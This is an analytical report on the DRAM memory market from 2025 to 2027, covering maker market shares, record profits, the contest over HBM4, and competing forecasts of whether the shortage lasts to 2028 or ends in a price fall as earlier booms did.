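Micron lost market share over the year, but how much it lost is less certain. China Flash Market put Micron's DRAM revenue at $8.98 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 22.4% of the market, while TrendForce put it at about $10.7 billion. China Flash Market may have used Micron's June-to-August accounts without adjusting them to the calendar quarter. Measured from 22.4%, Micron's share fell by less than two percentage points over the year instead of five.

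### CXMT and the revised second quarter

In August, Counterpoint put CXMT's second-quarter share at 7% (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share*). In September it published a table with 10% for the same quarter, and it used 10% again in November. That is a large revision for a company of this size, and Counterpoint gave no reason for it with the new table.

In the same table, Counterpoint also revised Samsung's share from 39% to 38%, SK hynix's from 26% to 25% and Micron's from 25% to 24%. Adding about $5 billion to CXMT's revenue alone produces the changes in all four companies' shares, because a larger total makes every other share smaller. Samsung's reduction therefore probably has nothing to do with its own sales. CXMT had recently listed its shares, and Counterpoint may have replaced an estimate with figures from CXMT's accounts. TrendForce's September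 figure for CXMT, 9.5%, was close to Counterpoint's revised one.

CXMT has no measurable share of HBM, so falling HBM prices did not hold back its growth. It was also selling to better customers, and in the second quarter it earned more from server memory than from phone memory for the first time, according to TrendForce. CXMT reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, up 613% in a year (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). That is $17 billion at about seven yuan to the dollar, or 9% of the world total. The company credits the shortage, higher prices, larger sales volumes and lower production costs. The higher volumes help explain why it gained three points more share than its product mix would predict. How far it can keep expanding depends on its factories and on export controls.

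### Record profits at every maker

Samsung Electronics reported an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) for the third quarter, up 783% from a year earlier and 20% from its previous record, set in the second quarter. The chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of that on revenue of 147.1 trillion, a margin of about 72% (Baburajan, 2026, *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). Samsung's other businesses, including a loss-making phone business, together contributed less than 1% of the profit.

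The margin on memory was probably higher still. The chip division also includes a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that memory alone brought in 140.7 trillion won. Before the full results came out, 권 expected the division's other businesses to still be losing money, though less than before. If they did no better than break even, memory earned all of the division's profit, and its margin was at least 76%.

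SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its profit was 632% higher than a year earlier. Although SK hynix lost four points of DRAM share, its operating margin was higher than that of Samsung's chip division.

| | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Profit margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
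| Samsung, chip division | July to September | 147.1 trillion won | 72% operating |
| SK hynix | July to September | 104.6 trillion won | 80% operating |
| Micron | March to May | $41.5 billion | 84.9% gross |
| CXMT | July to September | 118.7 billion yuan | 89.5% gross |

Gross and operating margins are not comparable, because a gross margin deducts only the cost of making the chips, while an operating margin also deducts research, sales and administration. The table's revenue figures for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also include products other than DRAM. On DRAM alone, Micron had a gross profit of $27.3 billion on revenue of $31.3 billion, a gross margin of 87%. It forecast total revenue of about $50 billion and a gross margin of about 86% for June to August.

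CXMT has the highest gross margin in the table, although it trails the leaders in technology and sells almost no HBM. Accounting differences could explain a gap of a few points, but CXMT's margin fits the other evidence that conventional memory was the most profitable kind to sell in 2026.

The growth implied by the market shares is reasonably close to the growth in the company accounts. The shares imply that Samsung's DRAM revenue was 5.4 times its level of a year earlier and SK hynix's was 4.1 times. In the accounts, Samsung's memory revenue was 5.3 times its year-earlier level and SK hynix's total revenue was 4.3 times, both in won and including NAND.

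### The contest for HBM4

Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake SK hynix in HBM in 2027. Samsung was still well behind in the second quarter of 2026, the latest quarter in Counterpoint's HBM revenue table.

| Share of HBM revenue | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter 2025 | 15% | 64% | 21% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 23% | 56% | 21% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
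| First quarter 2026 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |

LaPedus attributes Samsung's low share in the first half of 2025 partly to restrictions on exports to China. Samsung's share more than doubled in a year, with most of the gain coming in the second quarter of 2026. It would take the lead if it gained another nine points from SK hynix.

Hwang bases the forecast on the shift from HBM3E to HBM4. SK hynix dominated HBM3E, but its growth has slowed, while customers have responded well to Samsung's HBM4. Chen (2026) reported a similar forecast in June in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*. Market watchers expected Samsung to make more DRAM for HBM4 on its 1c node and to raise its HBM4 prices in 2027, which would increase its revenue share even without extra volume.

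Samsung also makes its own base die, the chip at the bottom of an HBM stack that connects the memory to the processor. Its foundry makes the die on a 4-nanometre process, so higher HBM4 output also uses more foundry capacity. 권 reports that Samsung is increasing supplies of HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. In the summer, Samsung's management expected HBM4 sales to triple in the third quarter, according to S&P Global (2026).

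The jump to 33% is weaker evidence for the forecast than it appears. Counterpoint said most HBM revenue in that quarter still came from HBM3E, and it expected HBM4 shipments to become visible only in the second half of the year, so Samsung may have gained much of that share with the older product. SK hynix is expanding too. It expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, and it plans to run its M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4. In 2027 it plans to move more production to its own 1c process. Micron had already earned more than $1 billion from HBM4 by June, and its output of twelve-chip HBM4 stacks was growing about twice as fast as HBM3E had at the same stage.

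Leading in HBM would add little to Samsung's share of DRAM revenue at current prices. HBM brings in about a tenth of that revenue, so gaining ten points of the HBM market would raise Samsung's share of all DRAM by about one point. The effect would be larger if HBM prices rose. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compared with an average of $1.90 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026.

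TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026 already point that way, with contract prices rising 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. If HBM is a tenth of revenue, the midpoints of those ranges imply that its average price would rise by roughly 60% in three months. The ranges are too wide for that figure to be reliable, but they do imply that HBM prices would rise faster than conventional DRAM prices, which would happen as newer HBM4 replaced cheaper HBM3E. Product mix would then favour the companies with the most HBM, including SK hynix, and hurt CXMT, whose share Counterpoint expects to come under further pressure as its rivals ship more HBM4.

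## The case that the shortage will last until 2028 or later

TechRadar quotes Jeongku Choi of Counterpoint as saying, "AI has turned memory from a commodity into a valuable scarce resource." Choi means that large buyers now compete for guaranteed supply instead of haggling over price. According to 凤凰网, Counterpoint expects prices to stay strong throughout 2027 because long-term agreements support them and most new factories will not open until 2028.

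### How long the shortage is expected to last

Samsung's memory chief, Kim Jaejune, said on 30 April 2026 that significant shortages would last at least through 2027, according to Borecraft (2026), a hardware blog. By July, Kim expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, according to Chen (2026, *Samsung*) of DIGITIMES. In October, Samsung still expected it to last through 2028.

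SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026) reports that in August the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave the same date but said nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last. Kwak saw no clear signs of a downturn and thought the next one would look nothing like those of past decades.

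The longest estimate comes from Simon Chen, chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells them as modules and drives. Tom's Hardware reports that he said in July that the DRAM shortage would last another ten years, and that the industry could return to the question of an AI bubble after 2030. According to Wccftech, the chief executive of Phison, which makes controller chips for flash drives, says suppliers internally estimate that the shortage will last until 2030, and possibly for a decade.

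The research firm TechInsights makes the more limited claim that memory makers' long-run profit margins will settle above the average of earlier cycles, partly because long-term agreements may make prices less volatile. SemiAnalysis calls the shortage a once-in-four-decades event but attributes it to the same slow supply response that drives ordinary memory cycles, an explanation that supports a long shortage but not a permanent one.

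A shortage can last even if prices stop rising. Peter Shu, chairman of the module maker Transcend, expects DRAM and NAND prices to level off and sees little chance that they will fall. But TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to pick up again in the first quarter of 2027.

### The premises

One argument that the shortage will last until 2028 or later is that new factories will arrive too late to help before then. Samsung expects the industry to invest much more in 2027, but says this will add little to output in 2028 because a new factory takes so long to build and start up. According to 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026), Samsung also points to HBM4E and HBM5, the generations after HBM4, which will have larger chips and more layers of metal wiring. Each gigabit of HBM will then displace more conventional DRAM than it does now.

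Another premise is that AI needs more memory of every kind, including the DDR and LPDDR that agents use. Bloomingbit (2026) reports that Counterpoint expected servers to account for 56% of all memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025. Simon Chen also expects demand from robots, driverless vehicles and satellites, which could add tens of billions of devices. TechInsights says current demand forecasts largely leave out humanoid robots and other autonomous machines, so demand could exceed those forecasts later in the decade.

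The remaining premise is that large buyers now sign contracts lasting years. According to Ganglani (2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), SK hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has signed with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and has already sold all the HBM it plans to supply in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*).

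If factories are late and demand keeps growing, the shortage will last into 2028 whether or not buyers sign long-term agreements. The agreements matter more for prices, which they could hold up for a while after supply improves.

Plants begun in 2026 and 2027 should be running by 2030, so a shortage that lasts until then or beyond would require demand to keep outgrowing the new capacity, or makers to build less than they could. Simon Chen expects both. Chen thinks the three leading makers learned from past downturns and will expand cautiously, while Chinese makers cannot get enough equipment.

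### Who gains from being believed

A customer who expects shortages until 2030 is more likely to sign a long contract at today's prices than one who expects a surplus in 2028, so memory makers benefit when customers believe their warnings. They also benefit when investors believe those warnings. SK hynix raised $26.5 billion from a US share sale in July to expand HBM production.

Adata has the most direct interest. It held more than 30 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) of chips in late February and NT$40 billion at the end of April, and Simon Chen wanted to hold NT$50 billion by June. That stock gains value as prices rise, and module makers will pay more for the chips, or for modules made from them, if they expect the shortage to continue.

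Research firms have less to gain from any particular forecast than memory makers do, since their customers include both buyers and sellers of memory. But their forecasts are not fully independent of the makers' forecasts. Counterpoint's outlook depends on factory schedules and supply contracts, which it learns about largely from the makers. Samsung said in October that it based its expectation for 2028 on the opinions of various market-research firms. The agreement between makers and research firms on 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached that date separately.

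The makers are also investing in expansion, which they would regret if demand collapsed. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone, so the spending doesn't show great confidence in demand several years ahead.

Investors had become doubtful by the autumn. SK hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its record results but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow. Samsung reported record profits the next day, and its shares then fell, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026).

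### The forecasts for 2026

Apart from the premises of the argument itself, the best evidence that the shortage will last is that forecasters repeatedly underestimated the boom. Most of their published forecasts cover all memory, so they are not directly comparable with DRAM revenue.

In December 2025 Counterpoint Research forecast that the memory market would double to more than $400 billion in 2026 (*Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, 2025). TrendForce forecast $551.6 billion (I-Connect007, *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue*), which was 134% more than in 2025 (DragonSlayer101, *The memory boom is back*). In April 2026 TechInsights forecast growth of 248%, to $706 billion (*McClean Report April 2026*, 2026).

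In June, Counterpoint raised its forecast to 1,500 trillion won, 4.2 times the 2025 figure. The Korea Times (2026) converts this to $975 billion, Design & Reuse's *Memory Market in 2026 Set to Quadruple Compared to 2025* to $1 trillion, and Bloomingbit to about $1.09 trillion. The difference probably comes from exchange rates, so the multiple is a better guide to Counterpoint's forecast.

In March, Gartner forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 151% and DRAM prices 125% (Pant, 2026, *Forecast*). DRAM revenue in 2025 was about $154 billion, based on Counterpoint's figure for the first quarter and TrendForce's figures for the other three. At Gartner's growth rate, revenue in 2026 would be about $385 billion.

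| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Revenue in 2026 | Multiple of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint | December 2025 | All memory | Above $400 billion | 2 |
| TrendForce | Early 2026 | All memory | $551.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Gartner | March 2026 | DRAM only | About $385 billion | 2.5 |
| TechInsights | April 2026 | All memory | $706 billion | 3.5 |
| Counterpoint | June 2026 | All memory | About $1 trillion | 4.2 |

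TrendForce's DRAM revenue figures for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about $444 billion. With three months of the year left, DRAM alone had passed Gartner's DRAM forecast and Counterpoint's minimum of $400 billion for all memory.

If fourth-quarter DRAM revenue matches the third quarter's or exceeds it by up to 20%, DRAM revenue for the year will be $637–675 billion, more than TrendForce forecast for all memory. NAND revenue of only $31–69 billion for the year would then take the combined total past TechInsights' forecast.

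Counterpoint's June forecast may turn out about right. Memory other than DRAM, almost all of it NAND, brought in roughly $66 billion in 2025 based on Gartner's market total, or $82 billion based on the total implied by TrendForce's forecast. According to Choi, NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about five times its year-earlier level. If NAND revenue for all of 2026 is four times its 2025 level, total memory revenue will be between $0.9 trillion and $1 trillion.

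Price forecasts were even further off. In December 2025, Hwang (2025) expected DRAM prices to rise 15–20% in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint later measured memory price increases of 80–90% that quarter, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that prices also exceeded the firm's highest scenario, the "AI Stretch Case".

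### Profits to 2028

In April, TechInsights also projected $1.6 trillion in DRAM operating income on revenue of $2 trillion for 2026–2028 (*$1.6 Trillion in Profit*, 2026). Its later second-quarter update put the operating income of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at about $1.7 trillion.

TechInsights' April forecast implies an operating margin of 80% for the whole industry over three years. SK hynix, one of the industry's most profitable companies, reached that margin in the third quarter of 2026, its best quarter so far, while Samsung's chip division made 72%.

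TechInsights expects the three makers to generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, from 2026 through 2028. It expects about $300 billion of that in 2026, which leaves an average of $500 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. The 2026 amount alone would be about 65% more than the companies' DRAM businesses generated in the previous decade.

The April revenue forecast doesn't require DRAM prices to keep rising. If the $2 trillion covers the whole market, sales in 2027 and 2028 need to average only $165–170 billion a quarter, less than the $192.6 billion of the third quarter of 2026. If it covers only the three largest makers, their sales need to average about $180 billion a quarter, compared with $168 billion in the third quarter. Makers expect to ship more bits in those years, so revenue could still reach the forecast if the average price fell somewhat,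 but not if it fell close to its 2025 level.

### What the low forecasts prove

The forecasters mainly underestimated how much buyers would pay. Gartner's forecasts for revenue and price growth implied about 12% more bits in 2026 (2.51 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 1.12), and shipments probably grew about 10% over the year to the third quarter. Shipments grew this little even though prices rose more than forecast, which supports the view that high prices bring little extra output within a few quarters, but it is not evidence about output in 2028.

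The low forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the firms all missed the same surge in demand in the same year. Many forecasters start from the latest prices and expect only part of the change that follows, so their forecasts are too low while prices are rising and too high once prices start to fall. A run of low forecasts would therefore occur in any strong boom, including one about to end.

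In December 2025 Choi expected price increases to ease from the second half of 2026, as makers fixed production problems and buyers resisted higher prices. The increases did slow in the third quarter, but by then prices had risen far more than Choi expected.

At least one more recent forecast was too high. In July, Adata predicted that third-quarter contract prices would rise 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND. TrendForce's figure for conventional DRAM was 13–18%, though Barclays found increases of 20–24% for DDR5 and DDR4. Choi puts the rise in the average NAND price at roughly 16%. Long-term agreements hold that average down, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

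Gartner's forecast also linked a 125% increase in DRAM prices to a shortage of only 6.3%. If a shortage that small can more than double prices, a modest fall in demand or a few extra factories could bring them down sharply. Hwang's December report warned that high prices could set off a cyclical downturn even while underlying demand for memory was growing.

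## The case that prices will fall as they did after earlier booms

Jim Handy, founder of the chip-research firm Objective Analysis, calls the rise in memory prices temporary and expects prices to return to their 2024 level, but gives no date. Memory makers based current output on demand forecasts from two years ago, which were too low. Handy expects prices to collapse when cloud companies slow their AI spending, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*.

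High prices pay for new factories, and the shortage leads buyers to order more memory than they use. These extra orders disappear when supply improves, so makers can have more memory to sell just as customers buy less than usual.

Extra orders during a shortage can lead to a large fall in orders afterwards. Suppose a server maker uses 100 modules a month and builds up three months' stock over a year of shortage by buying 125 a month. When supply improves, it uses up the stock over six months and buys only 50 a month. Its orders have fallen by 60%, although it uses as much memory as before.

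Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, calls this boom the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude." He says that races to add capacity have ended in crashes for 60 years. In *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, Roytburg (2026) also reports a conversation Shih had with a memory executive about three years earlier, when the industry was losing money. The executive was waiting for a better point in the cycle to start a factory. In hindsight, the downturn was the right time to start, because the factory would have been ready for the shortage.

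### Four booms since 1993

*Memory Mania*, by Patel and colleagues, describes four earlier booms. The table adds an estimate of the 2018–19 decline and a measure of the 2023 glut.

| Boom | What raised demand | How supply responded | When the market turned | How far it fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–96 | Windows PCs | New factories, better yields, about 50 more factory plans | Shortage in 1993–94, oversupply by 1995–96 | Prices down more than 60% |
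| 2009–10 | Smartphones and early cloud data centres | Little investment after the financial crisis | Peak in the first half of 2010 | Prices down 46% by November 2010, and further in 2011 |
| 2017–19 | Cloud servers | New capacity and newer process nodes | Peak in the second half of 2018 | Prices down roughly 60% by July 2019 |
| 2020–23 | Pandemic demand for electronics, plus panic orders | Mostly newer nodes in existing factories | Price peak in 2021 | 31 weeks of memory in stock in early 2023 |

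In the early 1990s Windows replaced text commands with graphics, and the average PC went from 1–2 megabytes of DRAM to 4–8. PC sales were also growing at double-digit rates. After a long slump in the late 1980s, DRAM makers could not meet demand even with most factories running at full capacity, and the leaders' gross margins rose well above 50%. Japanese and Korean companies then expanded aggressively. At one point the chip industry's investment exceeded 30% of the value of its production.

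Companies announced about 50 factory plans in 1995 and 1996, when the shortage was already turning into a glut. Earlier expansion and rising yields caused the first fall in prices. Factories take years to build, so most of the announced plans came too late to have caused it. They are better evidence that memory makers keep expanding after the market has turned.

The 2010 boom was shorter. Smartphone sales took off and the DRAM in a typical server rose from a few gigabytes to tens of gigabytes, while makers had cut investment sharply after the financial crisis. But phone makers were sensitive to price, and a common standard for phone memory made it easier to switch suppliers. Patel and colleagues put the contract price of DDR3, then the standard, at about $46.50 at its peak and $25 in November 2010. They give these as prices for a 2-gigabit chip, but the figures fit a 2-gigabyte module, which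 holds eight times as much. If these are module prices, DRAM cost $2.90 per gigabit at the peak and $1.56 in November. The average of $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026 lies between the two, so the shortage has returned prices to about their 2010 level, without adjusting for inflation.

Cloud companies drove the boom of 2017 and 2018 by buying more servers and putting more memory in each. Memory makers earned record profits and added capacity. Cloud companies then slowed their purchases, other customers used up their stocks, and prices fell by roughly 60%. Server modules cost about $1.00 per gigabit at the 2018 peak, and an 8-gigabyte PC module cost $25.50, or 40 cents per gigabit, in July 2019. The two products are not quite comparable, so the true fall could be several points more or less than 60%.

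Working and studying at home during the pandemic raised demand for PCs and for the servers that ran online services. Buyers ordered enough for years of use, often from two or three suppliers at once, and makers struggled to tell real demand from panic buying. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, puts memory inventories in the first quarter of 2023 at 31 weeks, or about seven months. In the 2019 slump, DRAM makers held three to five months of unsold stock.

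A fall in orders can be enough to end a memory shortage, even without a wave of new factories. Patel and colleagues describe no such wave before the slumps that followed 2010 and 2021. In the pandemic boom, makers were cautious about building, and shortages of labour and equipment slowed them further, yet the market still went from shortage to glut in under two years. Both slumps count against the argument that memory will stay scarce until 2028 because new factories will open late.

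### Why makers keep producing in a slump

A DRAM maker pays for most of a factory before selling any chips from it. Suppose each gigabit costs 20 cents to make, with 12 cents covering a share of the building and machines and 8 cents covering materials, power and wages. If the price falls to 12 cents, the maker loses 8 cents on each gigabit it sells. If it stops production, it loses 12 cents for each gigabit it would have made, because it has already spent that money on the factory. It is therefore better off producing at any price above 8 cents.

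A maker that cuts output also helps its rivals. In the mid-1990s there were about 20 significant makers, with an average market share of 5%. If one of them cut its output by a tenth, it lost a tenth of its sales but removed only 0.5% of the world's supply. Its rivals got most of the benefit of any increase in price.

Memory makers cut production in severe slumps. Patel and colleagues estimate that factories run at about 95% of capacity in a strong boom and at as little as 50% in a severe slump. Fixed costs are then spread over fewer chips, so each chip costs more to make while its price is falling, and very high margins can disappear quickly.

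Makers also keep moving to newer nodes during a slump, because a maker that stops saves money at first but soon has higher costs per bit than its rivals. Many DRAM makers of the 1990s fell behind and failed because low sales left them unable to pay for the next node.

### Who expects prices to fall, and how far

In late November 2026, TrendForce began to forecast a fall in DRAM prices. In its base scenario, price increases for conventional DRAM shrink each quarter in 2027, stop in the second half of the year and turn into decreases in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices of all DRAM products to start falling in the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce expects supply to keep growing, so slower growth in server shipments would be enough to ease the shortage.

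TrendForce had cut its revenue forecast two days earlier because some cloud companies had started to reduce orders for server memory and solid-state drives. Other cloud companies quickly took up the freed DRAM supply, but not the NAND. TrendForce expects a NAND surplus and falling NAND contract prices in 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If that forecast is right, the NAND boom will end a year before the DRAM boom.

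The reduced forecast still has DRAM revenue growing 69% in 2027, to $1.153 trillion. Much of that growth could occur with flat prices, because prices were much lower at the start of 2026 than at the end. The forecast implies revenue of about $682 billion in 2026, and so about $238 billion in the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in 40% more than all of 2026.

Jeff Pu, an analyst at the brokerage GF Securities, expects DRAM contract prices to rise 6% in the first quarter of 2027 and 3% in the second, then stay flat for the rest of the year. The earlier forecast was for quarterly rises of 10%, 7%, 5% and 3%, so the expected rise over the year has shrunk from 27% to 9%. For 2028, Pu gives three scenarios, in which conventional DRAM falls from $16 per gigabyte to $12, $8 or $4, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期，2028年基准情景常规DRAM价格或较2027年跌50%* (2026), a machine-written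 summary. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* also reports that Pu considers $8 the most likely.

Kang Kyung-soo of Counterpoint expects a smaller drop of 20–30% in 2028. By then SK hynix, Micron, Samsung and CXMT will all have new capacity, and cloud companies' investment may have almost stopped growing. Kang calls this a return to normal prices rather than a glut, because memory now going into servers would become available for phones and cars again (황, 2026, *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*).

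These forecasts are easier to compare in dollars per gigabit. The figure for Kang assumes that average prices rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, as TrendForce expects, and then stay flat until they fall.

| | Price per gigabit |
| --- | --- |
| Pu, 2027 | $2.00 |
| Average for all DRAM, third quarter 2026 | $1.90 |
| Kang, 2028 | $1.50–1.80 |
| Pu, 2028, best case for makers | $1.50 |
| Pu, 2028, most likely | $1.00 |
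| Pu, 2028, worst case for makers | $0.50 |
| Average for all DRAM, third quarter 2025 | $0.45–0.50 |
| Handy, if gross margins fall to zero | Below $0.40 |

The fall Kang describes would only take prices back to around their level in the spring and summer of 2026. The price Pu considers most likely is still about twice the average for the third quarter of 2025. Only the falls in Pu's worst case and Handy's forecast would undo the boom.

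Handy gives the most extreme warning, that gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters if this cycle follows earlier ones. If costs stayed the same, prices would have to fall by more than 80%, much faster than they did in 2010 or 2018–19. They would probably have to fall below their 2024 level, since Hutcheson considers the market to have been back to normal that year.

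Makers would still do well in Pu's scenarios. Micron's gross margin on DRAM was 87% from March to May 2026, when the industry's average price was about $1.50 per gigabit, so its costs were about 20 cents per gigabit. At that cost, a price of 50 cents would leave a gross margin of 60%, similar to the margins of the 1993–94 boom. Costs would rise if factories ran below capacity, but they could more than double before reaching that price. This helps to explain why Pu still views the three big makers favourably.

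Others who see a fall coming are less specific. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the shortage to ease considerably in 2027, but it expects the memory market to grow through 2028 and possibly decline in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Howell (2026) raises the risk of future overcapacity as a concern for US policy. The research firm IDC (2026) expects shortages beyond 2027 in important parts of the market but says the conditions behind them "won't hold indefinitely".

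Some buyers also predict a fall, and they have an interest in being believed, just as makers do when they predict shortages. A PC maker can negotiate lower prices if its suppliers fear a surplus. *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Acer's chairman expects Chinese supply to end the boom, and that he accused the big memory makers of using public shortage forecasts to signal prices to one another. But Dell, another PC maker, sees nothing that points to lower prices, as Rißka reports in *Analysten vs. Hersteller*. Peter Shu of Transcend, who also buys memory, expects prices to level off but not to fall.

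Investors have been more pessimistic than most forecasters. By July they were asking whether record spending on data centres would push DRAM back into oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Samsung's shares fell about 33% and SK hynix's about 34% in the three months to 20 November. Memory shares have turned before profits in almost every cycle of the past 30 years, so these falls are consistent with the start of a slump, but they are a poor guide to its timing. Goldman Sachs cut its price targets for both companies in November but judged that 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, according to 第一财经.

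Forecasts for 2028 deserve some suspicion, whatever they predict. Rißka notes that in February 2026 TrendForce raised some of its price forecasts by as much as half, 27 days after publishing them.

### How Counterpoint's outlook changed

Counterpoint seemed to change its forecast for the second half of 2027 twice. The first statement is from March 2026, when MS Hwang said, "There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half". PC Gamer used the quote as its headline and added "of 2027" outside the quotation marks. Hwang may have meant 2026, because the same remarks included a forecast that DRAM output would grow 26% "this year", and prices kept rising in the second half of 2026. But Hwang also said that new output would make little difference before the second half of 2027, which may be why PC Gamer chose that year.

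In June, Counterpoint expected the memory market to keep growing through the first half of 2027 but could not completely rule out a large price correction in the second half, according to 钛媒体's *机构：今年全球内存市场规模将达到1500万亿韩元*. That outlook is consistent with Hwang's earlier forecast if Hwang meant 2026, but if Hwang meant 2027, Counterpoint abandoned a confident forecast within three months.

The later change is clearer because three forecasts from September to November no longer include the risk of a large correction in late 2027. In September, Hwang (2026) wrote in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* that a gradual fall in prices was unlikely for at least a year and a half, or until about March 2028. In October, Kang expected stable prices through 2027, and in November, Counterpoint expected them to stay strong throughout that year.

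Counterpoint became more confident about prices even though it now expected more supply. In a September report, Hwang forecast that DRAM capacity would grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, with the expansion coming more than six months earlier than Counterpoint had thought. Hwang also mentioned the risk that server buyers will start placing duplicate orders. The report's 2027 forecast therefore depends on customers honoring their long-term agreements.

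Hutcheson wrote in November 2025 that it would be a surprise if such agreements came back, and that they would not last if they did, because "Customers never lose a thirst for lower prices." The agreements have since come back on a large scale. They will not be tested until the market price falls below the contract price and customers have a reason to leave.

### Is this boom different?

Hutcheson answered "No and Yes" when asked if DRAM was in a super-cycle. Economists use the term for an expansion that often lasts for decades, such as the spread of electricity or cars. A memory shortage doesn't meet that definition, and Hutcheson saw this one partly as an ordinary recovery from the 2023 glut. AI might meet it, with memory makers benefiting. But a long expansion in AI would not rule out slumps in memory, since DRAM prices crashed several times during the decades in which computers spread.

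Patel and colleagues recount past slumps but still expect this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones. One reason is that newer nodes add fewer bits. When density rose a hundredfold in a decade, it grew by about 58% a year, so makers could greatly increase output without building new factories. Density now doubles in a decade, which is only about 7% a year. If demand stopped growing for a year, better technology alone could have created a large surplus in the 1990s but would create only a small one today.

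The number of makers has also shrunk. Samsung has 38% of the market, so cutting its output by a tenth would remove nearly 4% of the world's supply. Gartner linked a 6.3% shortage to a doubling of prices in 2026, so such a cut by Samsung could noticeably slow a fall in price. Samsung would also keep more of the benefit than a maker with 5% of the market. IDC already sees deliberate restraint among the big makers, who are putting profit ahead of volume.

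Slower technological progress and fewer makers are real differences from the earlier booms, but both were already present during the slumps of 2019 and 2023. Those slumps fell within the decade in which density only doubled, and the same three companies dominated the market in both. The differences are therefore poor reasons to expect that there won't be another slump, though they may make it milder. CXMT also weakens the argument about the number of makers, since it nearly doubled its share of revenue in a year and gains little from limiting output.

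HBM is a newer difference from earlier booms. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* says memory is still cyclical but becoming less so, because most HBM is not a commodity. Customers design their processors around a particular kind of HBM and cannot easily switch suppliers. But HBM was only about a tenth of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, too little to steady the whole market. According to TechInsights, it also sells for about the same price per bit as conventional DRAM despite costing roughly three times as much to make. If HBM demand weakened, makers could switch those wafers to DDR and LPDDR and get more bits from each one.

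The four earlier booms are good evidence that prices will fall at some point. All of them ended in a slump, including two that ended without a wave of new factories and two that came after technological progress had slowed. That counts against Simon Chen's forecast of another ten years of shortage and the idea that prices will stay permanently at their current level.

Earlier booms are a better guide to whether prices will fall than to when. They usually ended within one or two years, although the boom of the 1990s may have lasted nearly three. Spot prices began to soar in May 2025, so a fall in early 2028 would make this boom one of the longest. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, which would make this boom longer than any of the four before it, but four booms are too few to rule that out. History is also a poor guide to the size of the fall, because makers have never had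 margins this high. Prices can drop further before anyone loses money, but makers can also afford to cut output long before losses force them to.

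## Whether makers cannot or will not produce more

DRAM makers can ship more bits by moving existing lines to a newer process node, fitting more machines into buildings they already own, or building new factories. A node change takes a few quarters to raise output, and filling an existing clean room (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) takes about a year. A new factory takes at least two years and often three. Until the factories now under construction open, makers can do little to raise output quickly. From about mid-2027 they will have more choice, because they can decide when to buy the machines that new clean rooms need to start production.

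### Newer nodes in existing factories

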